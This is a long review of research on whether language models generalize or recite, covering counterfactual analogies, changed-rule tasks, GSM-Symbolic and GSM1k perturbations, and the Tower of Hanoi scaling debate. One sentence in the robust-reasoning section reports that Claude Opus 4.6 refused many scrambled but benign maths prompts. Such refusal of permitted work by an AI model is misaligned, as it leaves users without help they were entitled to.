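Hodel and West used six kinds of change, including adding the next letter, removing a repeated one and sorting letters into order. With the shuffled alphabet and two-place steps, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six. It did about as well as before on removing a repeated letter and on sorting, perhaps because neither requires a letter that isn't already in the string. The 121 students who took the same test did well throughout. Hodel and West used the students' scores to confirm that the altered problems were reasonable, not as evidence about GPT-3.

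Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, shuffled 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, with seven different alphabets at each level, and also made two "alphabets" out of symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, 136 people scored 75.3%, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-3.5 35.0% and GPT-4 45.2%. These averages include the ordinary alphabet, where Lewis and Mitchell, unlike Webb and colleagues, already found the models somewhat behind people, so shuffling does not explain the whole gap. The trend is better evidence of its effect, because people's accuracy stayed roughly level however many letters moved, while the models' accuracy fell, and fell sharply again with symbols.

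A model might fail such a test because it ignores the new alphabet, so Lewis and Mitchell also asked plain questions such as which letter comes after "a". GPT-4 was right at least 93% of the time in every condition, so it could read the new order, yet it still failed many of the analogies. The check is less reassuring for GPT-3.5. In an alphabet with just two letters moved, it named the preceding letter correctly only 49% of the time when the question involved a moved letter.

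People and the models also made different kinds of mistakes. About 39% of people's wrong answers followed some other rule that fitted the example, like i j k e above, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. The models more often applied a rule that did not fit the example, and sometimes went back to the ordinary alphabet.

### The reply about counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled problems also test counting. On their account, a solver has to turn letters into positions in the shuffled alphabet. In the example above, b f z t is 6 7 8 9 and becomes 6 7 8 10. Applying the same change to p d i c, which is 21 22 23 24, gives 21 22 23 25, and the 25th letter is s. Language models at the time were bad at counting items in a list. They argued that even a model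 with a general procedure for analogies would therefore often fail this test.

Webb and colleagues tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. They didn't tell it to use code or mention that the letters' positions in the shuffled alphabet mattered, but it often wrote a program to look them up. With code, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from people's. GPT-4 without code scored 21.7%, and the code-running version scored 22.5% when told not to run any. GPT-4 did somewhat better when it wrote out its reasoning, but it still scored well below people. When asked how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, it was right only 10.8% of the time.

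The experiment was small. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), the preprint of the reply, reports testing the code-running version on 120 problems, all in one shuffled alphabet and graded by hand. When the model declined to answer, the researchers asked again until it did. These limitations probably don't explain a rise from about 22% to human level, and the control condition is strong evidence that running code caused the improvement.

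It is less clear what the improvement shows about analogy. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) argue that a solver needs to understand what "next" means in the given order, which is the abstract idea the altered problems were meant to test, but doesn't need to know that p is the 21st letter. They add that the inventors of letter-string puzzles, including Mitchell, deliberately excluded arithmetic on letter positions. They also note that code helped less with sorting and with repairing a faulty sequence, where converting letters to numbers is less useful.

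Webb and colleagues anticipated part of this. They concede that the code turned an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one about numbers, but point out that people also solve new problems by recasting them in familiar terms, and that GPT-4 found the conversion by itself. This is a good argument that GPT-4 with a code tool is more flexible than its raw scores suggested, but it does little to show that GPT-4's own skill with analogies did not depend on familiar material, because the program had removed the unfamiliar material before GPT-4 had to work out the analogy.

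The counting explanation is also more convincing for two-place steps than for one-place steps, because a one-place problem requires only the next letter, which GPT-4 could nearly always name in Lewis and Mitchell's check. That check is not decisive, since their alphabets had at most 20 letters out of place, while the one in the reply was completely shuffled.

In their second study, Lewis and Mitchell took the digit matrices, which Webb and colleagues had designed from scratch so that no model could have seen them, and moved the empty cell from the bottom right corner to a random position. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, although it had correctly located the blank in all nine check questions. Counting doesn't explain this drop. People scored 71.5% on the original matrices and 77.1% on the altered ones. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy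 or people's. A model trained to continue text may be more accurate when the blank is at the end, where the answer is the next thing to write. If so, GPT-4's success on the original matrices depended on a familiar layout, even though the problems were designed to be new.

Their other results are weaker. On the stories, GPT-4 was right all 18 times when the correct story came first and 13 of 18 times when it came second, while people scored 78% in either order. But 18 stories is a small sample. On letter strings that combined the basic change with two or three further complications, people scored only about 26% to 32%, so there was little room for accuracy to fall further.

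### The same alphabet in 2026

If the counting explanation is right, a model that keeps better track of positions should pass without code. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, later gave the shuffled-alphabet problems to five newer models, apparently without a code tool. Each model answered 600 problems at each step size. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

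| Model | One-place steps | Two-place steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

People in the study by Webb and colleagues scored 51.5% on the two-place problems, so four of the five models beat them. GPT-5.4 got 89.3% of the one-place problems right even at its lowest reasoning setting. The 2024 scores therefore no longer show what language models can do, but publications still cite them as if they did. The University of Amsterdam (2025) presented Lewis and Mitchell's findings as a challenge to the idea that "AI models like GPT-4" can reason as humans do, and *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) used the scores of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to conclude that language models do significantly worse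 after even small variations.

The new scores fit the counting explanation but don't confirm it, because these models differ from GPT-4 in many other ways. The scores also vary widely between kinds of problem. Qwen3.8-27B repaired only 3% of faulty sequences with two-place steps but averaged about 75% on the other five kinds. GLM-5.3's accuracy fell by half when the step grew from one place to two, which would be surprising if it had learned the general idea of moving along a list.

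Another problem is that Long and colleagues used a single shuffled alphabet from the existing benchmark. That alphabet has been public, with worked examples, since 2023, so it may now be in the training data. Exposure alone can't explain a score of 99%, since the weaker models had the same opportunity to learn from it. But a near-perfect score would be stronger evidence of a general procedure if the alphabet were generated on the day of the test, and a program can produce any number of new alphabets.

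### Eleven tasks with one rule changed

Lewis and Mitchell took their design and their check questions from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023). Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function $f_w(x)$, where $x$ is the question and $w$ is the set of conditions under which the answer holds, such as the number base or the starting position in chess. Most tests vary only $x$. A counterfactual task changes $w$ and states the change in the prompt, while the method of solution stays the same. The new conditions can appear in the training data, as long as they are rarer there than the usual ones.

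For example, 46 + 27 is 73 in base 10 but 74 in base 9. Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, so a carry happens at nine. Six plus seven is thirteen, which is one nine and four over, so the solver writes 4 and carries 1. Four plus two plus the carried 1 is seven. Wu and colleagues chose only sums whose answers differ between the two bases, so a model that gave the base-10 answer would always be wrong.

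Each task comes with a comprehension check, an easier question whose answer also changes under the new rule. For base 9, the model must say which number follows a given one. For example, 20 follows 18, because base 9 has no digit 9. If a model fails both the check and the task, it may not have understood the rule. If it passes the check but fails the task, it understood the rule well enough to answer a simple question but could not apply it to the task. The table shows some of GPT-4's scores, as percentages, when it was prompted to think step by step.

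| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Giving the output of a Python program | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Drawing a logical conclusion | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Giving objects' coordinates in a room | Directions rotated by 180 degrees | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100 |
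| Naming a note in a well-known tune | Keys other than C major | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One attribute follows a new rule | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

The chess result is barely better than guessing, which would score 50%. In ordinary chess, once the king's pawn has advanced, the bishop beside the king can move to the square the pawn left. If a knight starts in the bishop's place, it can't make that move. GPT-4 could always say where the pieces started but could rarely use that information to judge an opening. On most of the other tasks, it stayed above chance.

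Some of the results look like the effect of memorized patterns. GPT-4 added more accurately in base 8 (60.2%) and base 16 (74.0%), which programmers use, than in base 9 (38.6%) or base 11 (56.5%). There is no obvious reason for a general addition procedure to work better in common bases. Scores on altered guitar tunings were also highest for one that guitarists often use. A more capable model was not always more adaptable. When directions were rotated by 180 degrees, a version of Google's PaLM 2 located all the objects correctly 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

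Other details suggest that the ability is partly general. GPT-4 scored 97.3% in base 8 after one worked example, and 88.4% in base 9 after 16. So it could do most of this arithmetic, but often failed when given only a description of the rule. MIT's *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated* (2024) therefore goes too far in concluding that the drops indicate "a lack of generalizable addition ability". Wu and colleagues more carefully describe reasoning and reciting as two ends of a continuum. They found that models that scored higher under the usual rules generally also scored higher under the changed ones.

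The size of a drop is harder to interpret than its direction, because the altered task may be harder. Sums in base 9 tend to have more digits than in base 10, and a musician asked for a note in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. Wu and colleagues acknowledge both points, but they tested no people, so they could only conjecture that people would adapt if given enough time. Changing the rules could also make a test too easy. In the logic task, they made premises false by swapping words, such as replacing "dogs" with "headphones" in a true statement. A model could swap the words back and solve the familiar problem, so GPT-4's score of 82.7% may overstate how well it reasons from false premises.

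All these scores come from 2023 models, and later studies have used related tasks more often than these exact ones. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested small models trained by reinforcement learning on rules that contradict known facts. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a seven-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for a three-billion-parameter one. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) uses "counterfactual" in a different sense, for questions about what would have happened if something in a program's run had been different. Open models of up to 72 billion parameters and commercial reasoning models could work out what the code did but handled the what-if questions poorly. Reinforcement learning on such questions about code then improved the open models' answers to what-if mathematics problems in ordinary language, which the training had not included.

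## School mathematics problems with changed names, numbers and details

Adding in base 9 or using a shuffled alphabet may be harder than the usual task, so a drop in accuracy is difficult to interpret. A milder test keeps the rules and changes only details that should not affect the solution. If a model solves a problem about Oliver's kiwis but fails the same problem about Mia's plums, added difficulty is unlikely to be the reason.

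*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday. The total is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190. Replacing the name, the fruit and the two numbers with variables turns this into a template. Someone picks $x$ pieces of fruit on Friday, $y$ on Saturday and $2x$ on Sunday, so the answer is always $3x+y$. A program can then fill in any values. If Mia picks 31 plums on Friday and 40 on Saturday, for example, the answer is 133. The last step is to add a clause that sounds relevant but isn't, such as that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. The answer is still 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

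### A hundred problems in fifty versions

Mirzadeh and colleagues made templates from 100 problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and generated 50 versions of each, which gave 50 sets of 100 problems. They tested 25 models, most of them open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and put eight solved examples in each prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

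| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that changing the numbers in a problem lowered scores more than changing the names, and adding an irrelevant clause lowered them far more than either. Including eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt didn't help most models. They also stressed that scores varied from one problem set to another, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B. They hypothesized that the models cannot reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data.

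The evidence from changing names and numbers is weak. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* shows that scores on sets of 100 problems vary a lot by chance. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, its scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically be about 18 points apart. The post also tested whether each model's change in score from the original problems was larger than chance would produce. Of the 25 models, 21 showed no significant difference, three did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. Two of those four significant results may be wrong, because the published table gives Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b exactly the same scores on the new versions as their instruction-tuned counterparts, which looks like a copying error. A comparison using one model from each family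 did find some evidence of a general decline.

That decline could come from harder arithmetic. One GSM8K problem involves a total of 62 toys, but its template draws totals from 100 to 500. The post estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would do all the sums for this problem correctly 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is most of the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, although it comes from a single template. For Llama3-8B, the difference was under a point.

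Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment on 20 of the open models with a statistical model that lets each template have its own difficulty. Eight of the 20 showed a significant change. The researchers confirmed that the new versions contain larger numbers overall, and after they adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. Only two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, showed changes for which they found no explanation except patterns learned in training.

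Mirzadeh and colleagues now concede that their name-and-number results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, though they don't accept those assumptions and think extensive testing would add little. The irrelevant-clause results are much more robust. The post found a significant drop for every model, and one model's fall from 79% to 22% is too large to be plausibly explained by chance or arithmetic errors.

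### New problems written to match the old ones

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write 1,205 new problems without help from any language model, instead of altering GSM8K problems. They matched the new set, called GSM1k, to GSM8K on the number of steps and the size of the answers, so that larger numbers would not make the new problems harder. To check the match, they showed annotators four GSM8K problems and one new one. The annotators picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, other annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new set is if anything slightly easier.

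The worst models scored about 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has also seen the test. They think this is more likely than that leading companies filter test items out of their training data more carefully, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for just one model.

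Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it still got more than half of GSM1k right. Memorization seems to explain only part of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was 0.36. The Llemma models showed almost no drop, even though they had seen a few GSM8K problems in training.

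GSM1k is good evidence that the leading models of 2024 had not simply memorized GSM8K, but weaker evidence of general reasoning, because its problems are deliberately of the same kind as GSM8K's.

### Spread between equivalent versions

Both studies mainly compare averages. The spread of scores across equivalent versions of one problem can reveal more. Suppose two models attempt four versions of a problem 100 times each, with these invented results:

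| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 52 | 47 | 55 | 46 | 50 | 4 |
| Model B | 97 | 5 | 3 | 95 | 50 | 46 |

The two models have the same mean. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5 points here, so Model A seems equally unreliable on every version, as it would be if it had one method and often made mistakes. Model B's success depends almost entirely on which numbers appear in the problem, which would not happen if it used a general procedure. The spread also doesn't depend on a comparison with the original problem, which may be easier or more familiar, so the new versions only need to be as hard as each other.

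The spread that Mirzadeh and colleagues reported is less informative because each of their sets mixes 100 different problems, but it allows a rough estimate of how often a model's result changes between versions of the same problem. If a model solves a share $p_t$ of the versions of problem $t$, the variance in the number of correct answers per set is $\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)$, assuming results are independent. Gemma2-9b-it had a standard deviation of 2.99, which implies that it would get one of two random versions of a problem right and the other wrong about 18% of the time. For GPT-4o the figure is about 7%. Ordinary slips could account for much of this, and separating them from sensitivity to particular numbers would require testing each model several times on each version.

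Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) did make repeated attempts in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. In their "Alice in Wonderland" problem, Alice has $N$ brothers and $M$ sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is $M+1$, because Alice is also his sister. They made four versions with different numbers, none above seven, and ran each at least 30 times per prompt. GPT-4 averaged 48% but scored close to 0% on one version and close to 100% on another, much like Model B. On low-scoring versions, the most common answer was wrong, so a majority vote over many attempts would not have helped.

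Weak arithmetic can't explain this, because the models did well on all four versions when asked how many girls there are in total, which also has the answer $M+1$. They also did well when asked how many siblings Alice has. They could handle each part of the problem, but whether they combined the parts correctly depended on the numbers.

Nezhurina and colleagues also found large swings in reasoning models' scores on newer variants, including one with male and female friends in place of brothers and sisters. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% on that variant and o1-mini 53%, with strong fluctuations between versions. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 0.3%, although it got 94% on MATH-500, a set of much harder problems. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini fluctuated only slightly and scored above 70% across the variants. Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge as a key limitation that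 all the results come from a handful of templates. The results therefore show that the weakness exists but not how common it is.

A small spread in scores across versions doesn't prove that a model has a general procedure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the original Alice problem, scored near 100% on all four versions but did much worse on a close variant that was not yet public. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected contamination, so they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem to see whether this would produce the same pattern. Its scores on the original rose from near zero to high, but it still failed the variant.

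### Automatic rewriting and a missing answer

Writing templates by hand is slow, so other researchers have automated the changes. *ThinkBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model to propose a new setting for a problem and another to rewrite the problem sentence by sentence. Other models check each new sentence, then the whole problem, and send failures back for rewriting. One problem about two real numbers became a problem about the growth rates of two plant species, with the same equation and answer. The system also makes three noisy versions of each problem by adding typing errors or irrelevant text. Three undergraduates checked the versions of 30 problems and found that all still had the right answers.

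The problems came from the AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. Across all models, accuracy fell by an average of 24.9% on problems from 1983 to 2023 and 11.8% on problems from 2024 (both relative to the original score). The scoring rule inflates these drops because it averages the result on the new setting with the worst result on the three noisy versions. A model that gets each version right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get all three noisy versions right 51% of the time. Its altered score would be about 66%, which is 18% below its original score, even though it isn't sensitive to wording.

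The contrast between old and new problems is more informative. The scoring rule penalizes less accurate models more, and the models were generally less accurate on the 2024 problems, so the rule should have produced larger drops on those problems. The drops were smaller, which supports the view of Huang and colleagues that older problems had leaked into the training data. But only 30 problems were from 2024, and o1-preview's 3.3% drop on them amounts to half a problem.

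In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) devised an even simpler change for multiple-choice questions in any subject. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. A model can no longer pick the option it associates with the question, and has to rule out all the others. Accuracy fell by an average of 57% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and 50% on unpublished Spanish university-entrance questions. On MMLU in English, o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40% and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 66% to 9%.

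Memorization of the test probably isn't the main cause of these large drops, since scores fell almost as much on the unpublished questions. A score of 9% on four-option questions is also far below the 25% that guessing would give. Such a model must be avoiding the new option, which is a narrow kind of shortcut, perhaps because "none of the others" is seldom the right answer in the exams in its training data. Ruling out three options may also be harder than recognizing the right one, and without scores from people it's difficult to know how much of the drop to expect from a good reasoner.

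### Retests on newer models

This weakness has mostly disappeared from the leading models on school problems. It persists mainly on harder problems, with more unusual changes, and in smaller or open models.

The most direct retest is *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), which covers GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their irrelevant clauses, so the researchers had Opus 4.6 write 945 new ones. With all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses to be truly irrelevant. With those, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points for each model, which was statistically indistinguishable from no drop.

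GPT-4o was in the original study and also recovered, so the result reflects what the original test measured more than progress since 2024. The researchers argue that the models were making a reasonable guess, because people don't usually mention a number for no reason. But not every failure was reasonable. In one of the original problems, a shopper wants to know what to pay now, and the text mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview wrongly took 10% off today's prices.

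The filter may also have been too strict, removing clauses that were irrelevant but tempting. For example, it removed a remark that the same bags held 8 kilograms each last season, which many people would ignore. But a second check by Opus kept about 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. Another retest, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), had a similar result. The researchers applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic, and only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when they added distracting text.

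Using code to do the arithmetic seems to help models less than it once did. Długosz and colleagues found that writing code removed the effect of larger numbers in small, older models. But in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), a model that could already do the arithmetic reliably was least robust to new names and numbers when it solved the problems by writing code.

Results on harder problems are more mixed. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of AIME problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the word order or laying the letters out in a zigzag, and told the models how to undo each change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly kept their accuracy, while the accuracy of open models fell by up to 54% on average across the changes. Claude Opus 4.6 also became much less accurate, but mainly because it refused many of the scrambled prompts. Unscrambling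 is extra work, so these losses don't all reflect worse mathematics. In a separate experiment, they gave the models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. The open models became less accurate even without scrambling, which suggests that their own earlier working interferes with later problems.

Smaller changes can also cause errors on competition mathematics. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) renames variables, rewords problems, moves them to new settings or adds irrelevant details, and gives examples where leading models became less accurate. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

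## Puzzles made larger until the models fail

Changing the names or numbers in a school problem leaves it about as hard as before. Experimenters can also keep a problem's rules fixed and make it longer, to test whether a model's method still works at sizes that were rare in its training. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*. The researchers, who work at Apple and some of whom also worked on GSM-Symbolic, concluded that the reasoning models of the time lacked general problem-solving skills for planning. Critics replied within the month that the test was at fault.

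The Tower of Hanoi is the best-known of the puzzles. A stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, sits on the first of three pegs. The solver must move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To do this, the solver moves all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, then moves the others on top of it. This rule works at any size, so a solver who knows it needs no new idea for a larger puzzle. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution for $n$ disks has $2^n-1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

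| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $n$ disks to the third peg | $2^n-1$ |
| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers in a row with one empty space, only sliding or jumping forwards | $(n+1)^2-1$ |
| River Crossing | Ferry $n$ actors and their $n$ agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Grows roughly in line with $n$ |
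| Blocks World | Rearrange two stacks of blocks into one stack in a set order | Grows roughly in line with the number of blocks |

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared pairs of models in which one was trained to write a long chain of thought before answering and the other was not. The pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move. It accepted any legal route to the goal, but a single illegal move failed the attempt.

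### Three regimes and a collapse

On the smallest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models were ahead on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. In River Crossing, most failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 crossings, and the first mistake came as early as the fourth crossing.

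The chains of thought got longer as the puzzles grew, then unexpectedly got shorter near the size at which accuracy collapsed, although the models were mostly well below their token limits. This shortening was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took it as a sign of a basic limit on how far this kind of reasoning can scale.

In another experiment, they put an algorithm in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same sizes. For the Tower of Hanoi, this is good evidence that finding the method was not the main difficulty. The Checker Jumping result is harder to interpret because the algorithm in that prompt was a backtracking search, which tries every possible move and returns to an earlier position when it gets stuck. The models still had to find the solution, so the experiment did not test whether they could carry out a known series of moves.

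### Output limits and impossible crossings

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, made three main objections. The first was that long solutions exceed the token limit. At about ten tokens per move, a solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, which is over the limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all results above 12 disks. But the limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the solution takes only about 2,600 tokens.

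Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that models cut long answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain some incomplete lists, and perhaps some of the fall in reasoning effort, but not illegal moves near the beginning. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 or 50 of 255.

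The second objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With a boat that holds three people, nobody can get six or more pairs across, yet the grader counted every attempt at these sizes as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these sizes too. They point out that most of the models had already failed at three pairs, which is solvable.

The third objection was to scoring models on full move lists. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy, though from too few trials for firm statistics. The models could therefore state the algorithm, but programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks and probably in training data, so a correct program may be memorized. Shojaee and colleagues cite this as a reason for not allowing code. Writing the program and listing the moves test different things,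 and a model can succeed at the first and fail at the second.

Lawsen also notes that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just a valid one, although the grader accepted any valid solution. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, likewise blamed features of the experiment and described the result as an "agentic gap".

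### Shorter answers and an interactive board

Two later studies removed some of these problems. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on each puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. When two copies took turns, they did worse, and often moved back and forth between legal positions without making progress.

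In River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles, and the results changed completely. With a boat for four, the model reliably got 100 pairs across. A boat that size allows a simple routine in which two pairs cross, one pair comes back, and the process repeats. Every actor stays with the right agent, and moving all 100 pairs takes 197 crossings. The result shows that the model could write out nearly 200 correct moves when each was easy to work out. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three. With five pairs and that smaller boat, far fewer moves are safe, and the solver has to search for them.

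Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, turned the Tower of Hanoi into an interactive game. The model made one move at a time through a tool. The software blocked illegal moves, showed the new position after each move and kept a full history, so the model didn't have to remember where the disks were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without extended reasoning, failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They got stuck in loops. At eight disks, when a model came back to an earlier position, about 40% of the time it repeated a continuation it had already tried.

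This is stronger evidence that a model lacks a general procedure than a wrong move in a list of moves would be. Every legal position in the Tower of Hanoi can still lead to the goal, so a player with a general method can recover from an occasional slip, while a player who has learned only the usual sequence of moves may not know how to continue after leaving it. But the study used two older models and ran each condition only once, so it provides little evidence about models with long chains of thought.

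### How small errors add up

A model can also fail a long puzzle even when it knows the method. If errors are independent, a model with accuracy $p$ per move gets all $T$ moves right with probability $p^T$, as with the tokens of an exact-match answer. The shortest solution for ten disks takes 1023 moves, so the chance of a perfect run is about 0.36 when $p = 0.999$ and about 0.90 when $p = 0.9999$. The table gives this chance for several puzzle sizes.

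| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically zero | 2% | 66% |

Each added disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate per move makes accuracy drop steeply as disks are added. A model with 99.9% accuracy per move would solve 77% of eight-disk puzzles but only 2% of twelve-disk puzzles, although it follows the same rule throughout. A model that has the algorithm but sometimes makes mistakes should therefore show a steep drop.

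The same calculation shows how much small improvements in accuracy matter. A model's chance of a perfect run falls to one half after $\ln 0.5/\ln p$ moves, which is 69 moves at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth adds only about three disks to the puzzles a model can solve, but it lets the model complete other kinds of tasks that are ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) develops this argument and also finds that real models' accuracy per step does not stay constant over a long task.

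Apple's results don't fit a constant error rate per move either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was almost perfect at five disks. If that means 24 successes in 25 attempts, its accuracy per move was about 99.87%. At that rate it should have solved eight disks about 71% of the time, but it almost never did.

The position of the first mistake supports the same conclusion. On average, Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. The shortest solution for twelve disks begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve the puzzle for ten, so with a constant error rate, the first mistake should come at about the same point in both. Twenty-five attempts give only a rough average, but the model seems to have become less reliable on moves it could make correctly in a smaller puzzle.

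### Separating slips from a missing method

A rising error rate still doesn't settle whether the algorithm is missing, because a long text may make each step less reliable. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would need to measure the model's accuracy on single moves, by showing it one position from a large puzzle in a fresh prompt and asking for the next move. This would be repeated many times for each of many positions. If the model has the algorithm, it should usually be right wherever the position comes from, and its mistakes should vary between attempts. A model without the algorithm should keep making the same mistakes in certain positions, even with no long text before them.

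Dellibarda Varela and colleagues came close to this by asking for a few moves at a time, but they scored complete runs. One wrong move in any batch could still spoil the run, so their result rules out long answers as the cause of failure, but not accumulated error.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) provides better evidence. The researchers split a 20-disk puzzle into its 1,048,575 moves and had a model choose each move separately. They discarded answers that showed signs of unreliability, and repeated each call until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. The system made every move correctly. Voting removes mistakes that vary between attempts, but not consistent ones like those in the "Alice in Wonderland" problems. The correct move won every vote, so the model's mistakes were mostly the kind that vary. However, the researchers divided up the task themselves,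 so the result doesn't show that a model could organize such a long solution on its own.

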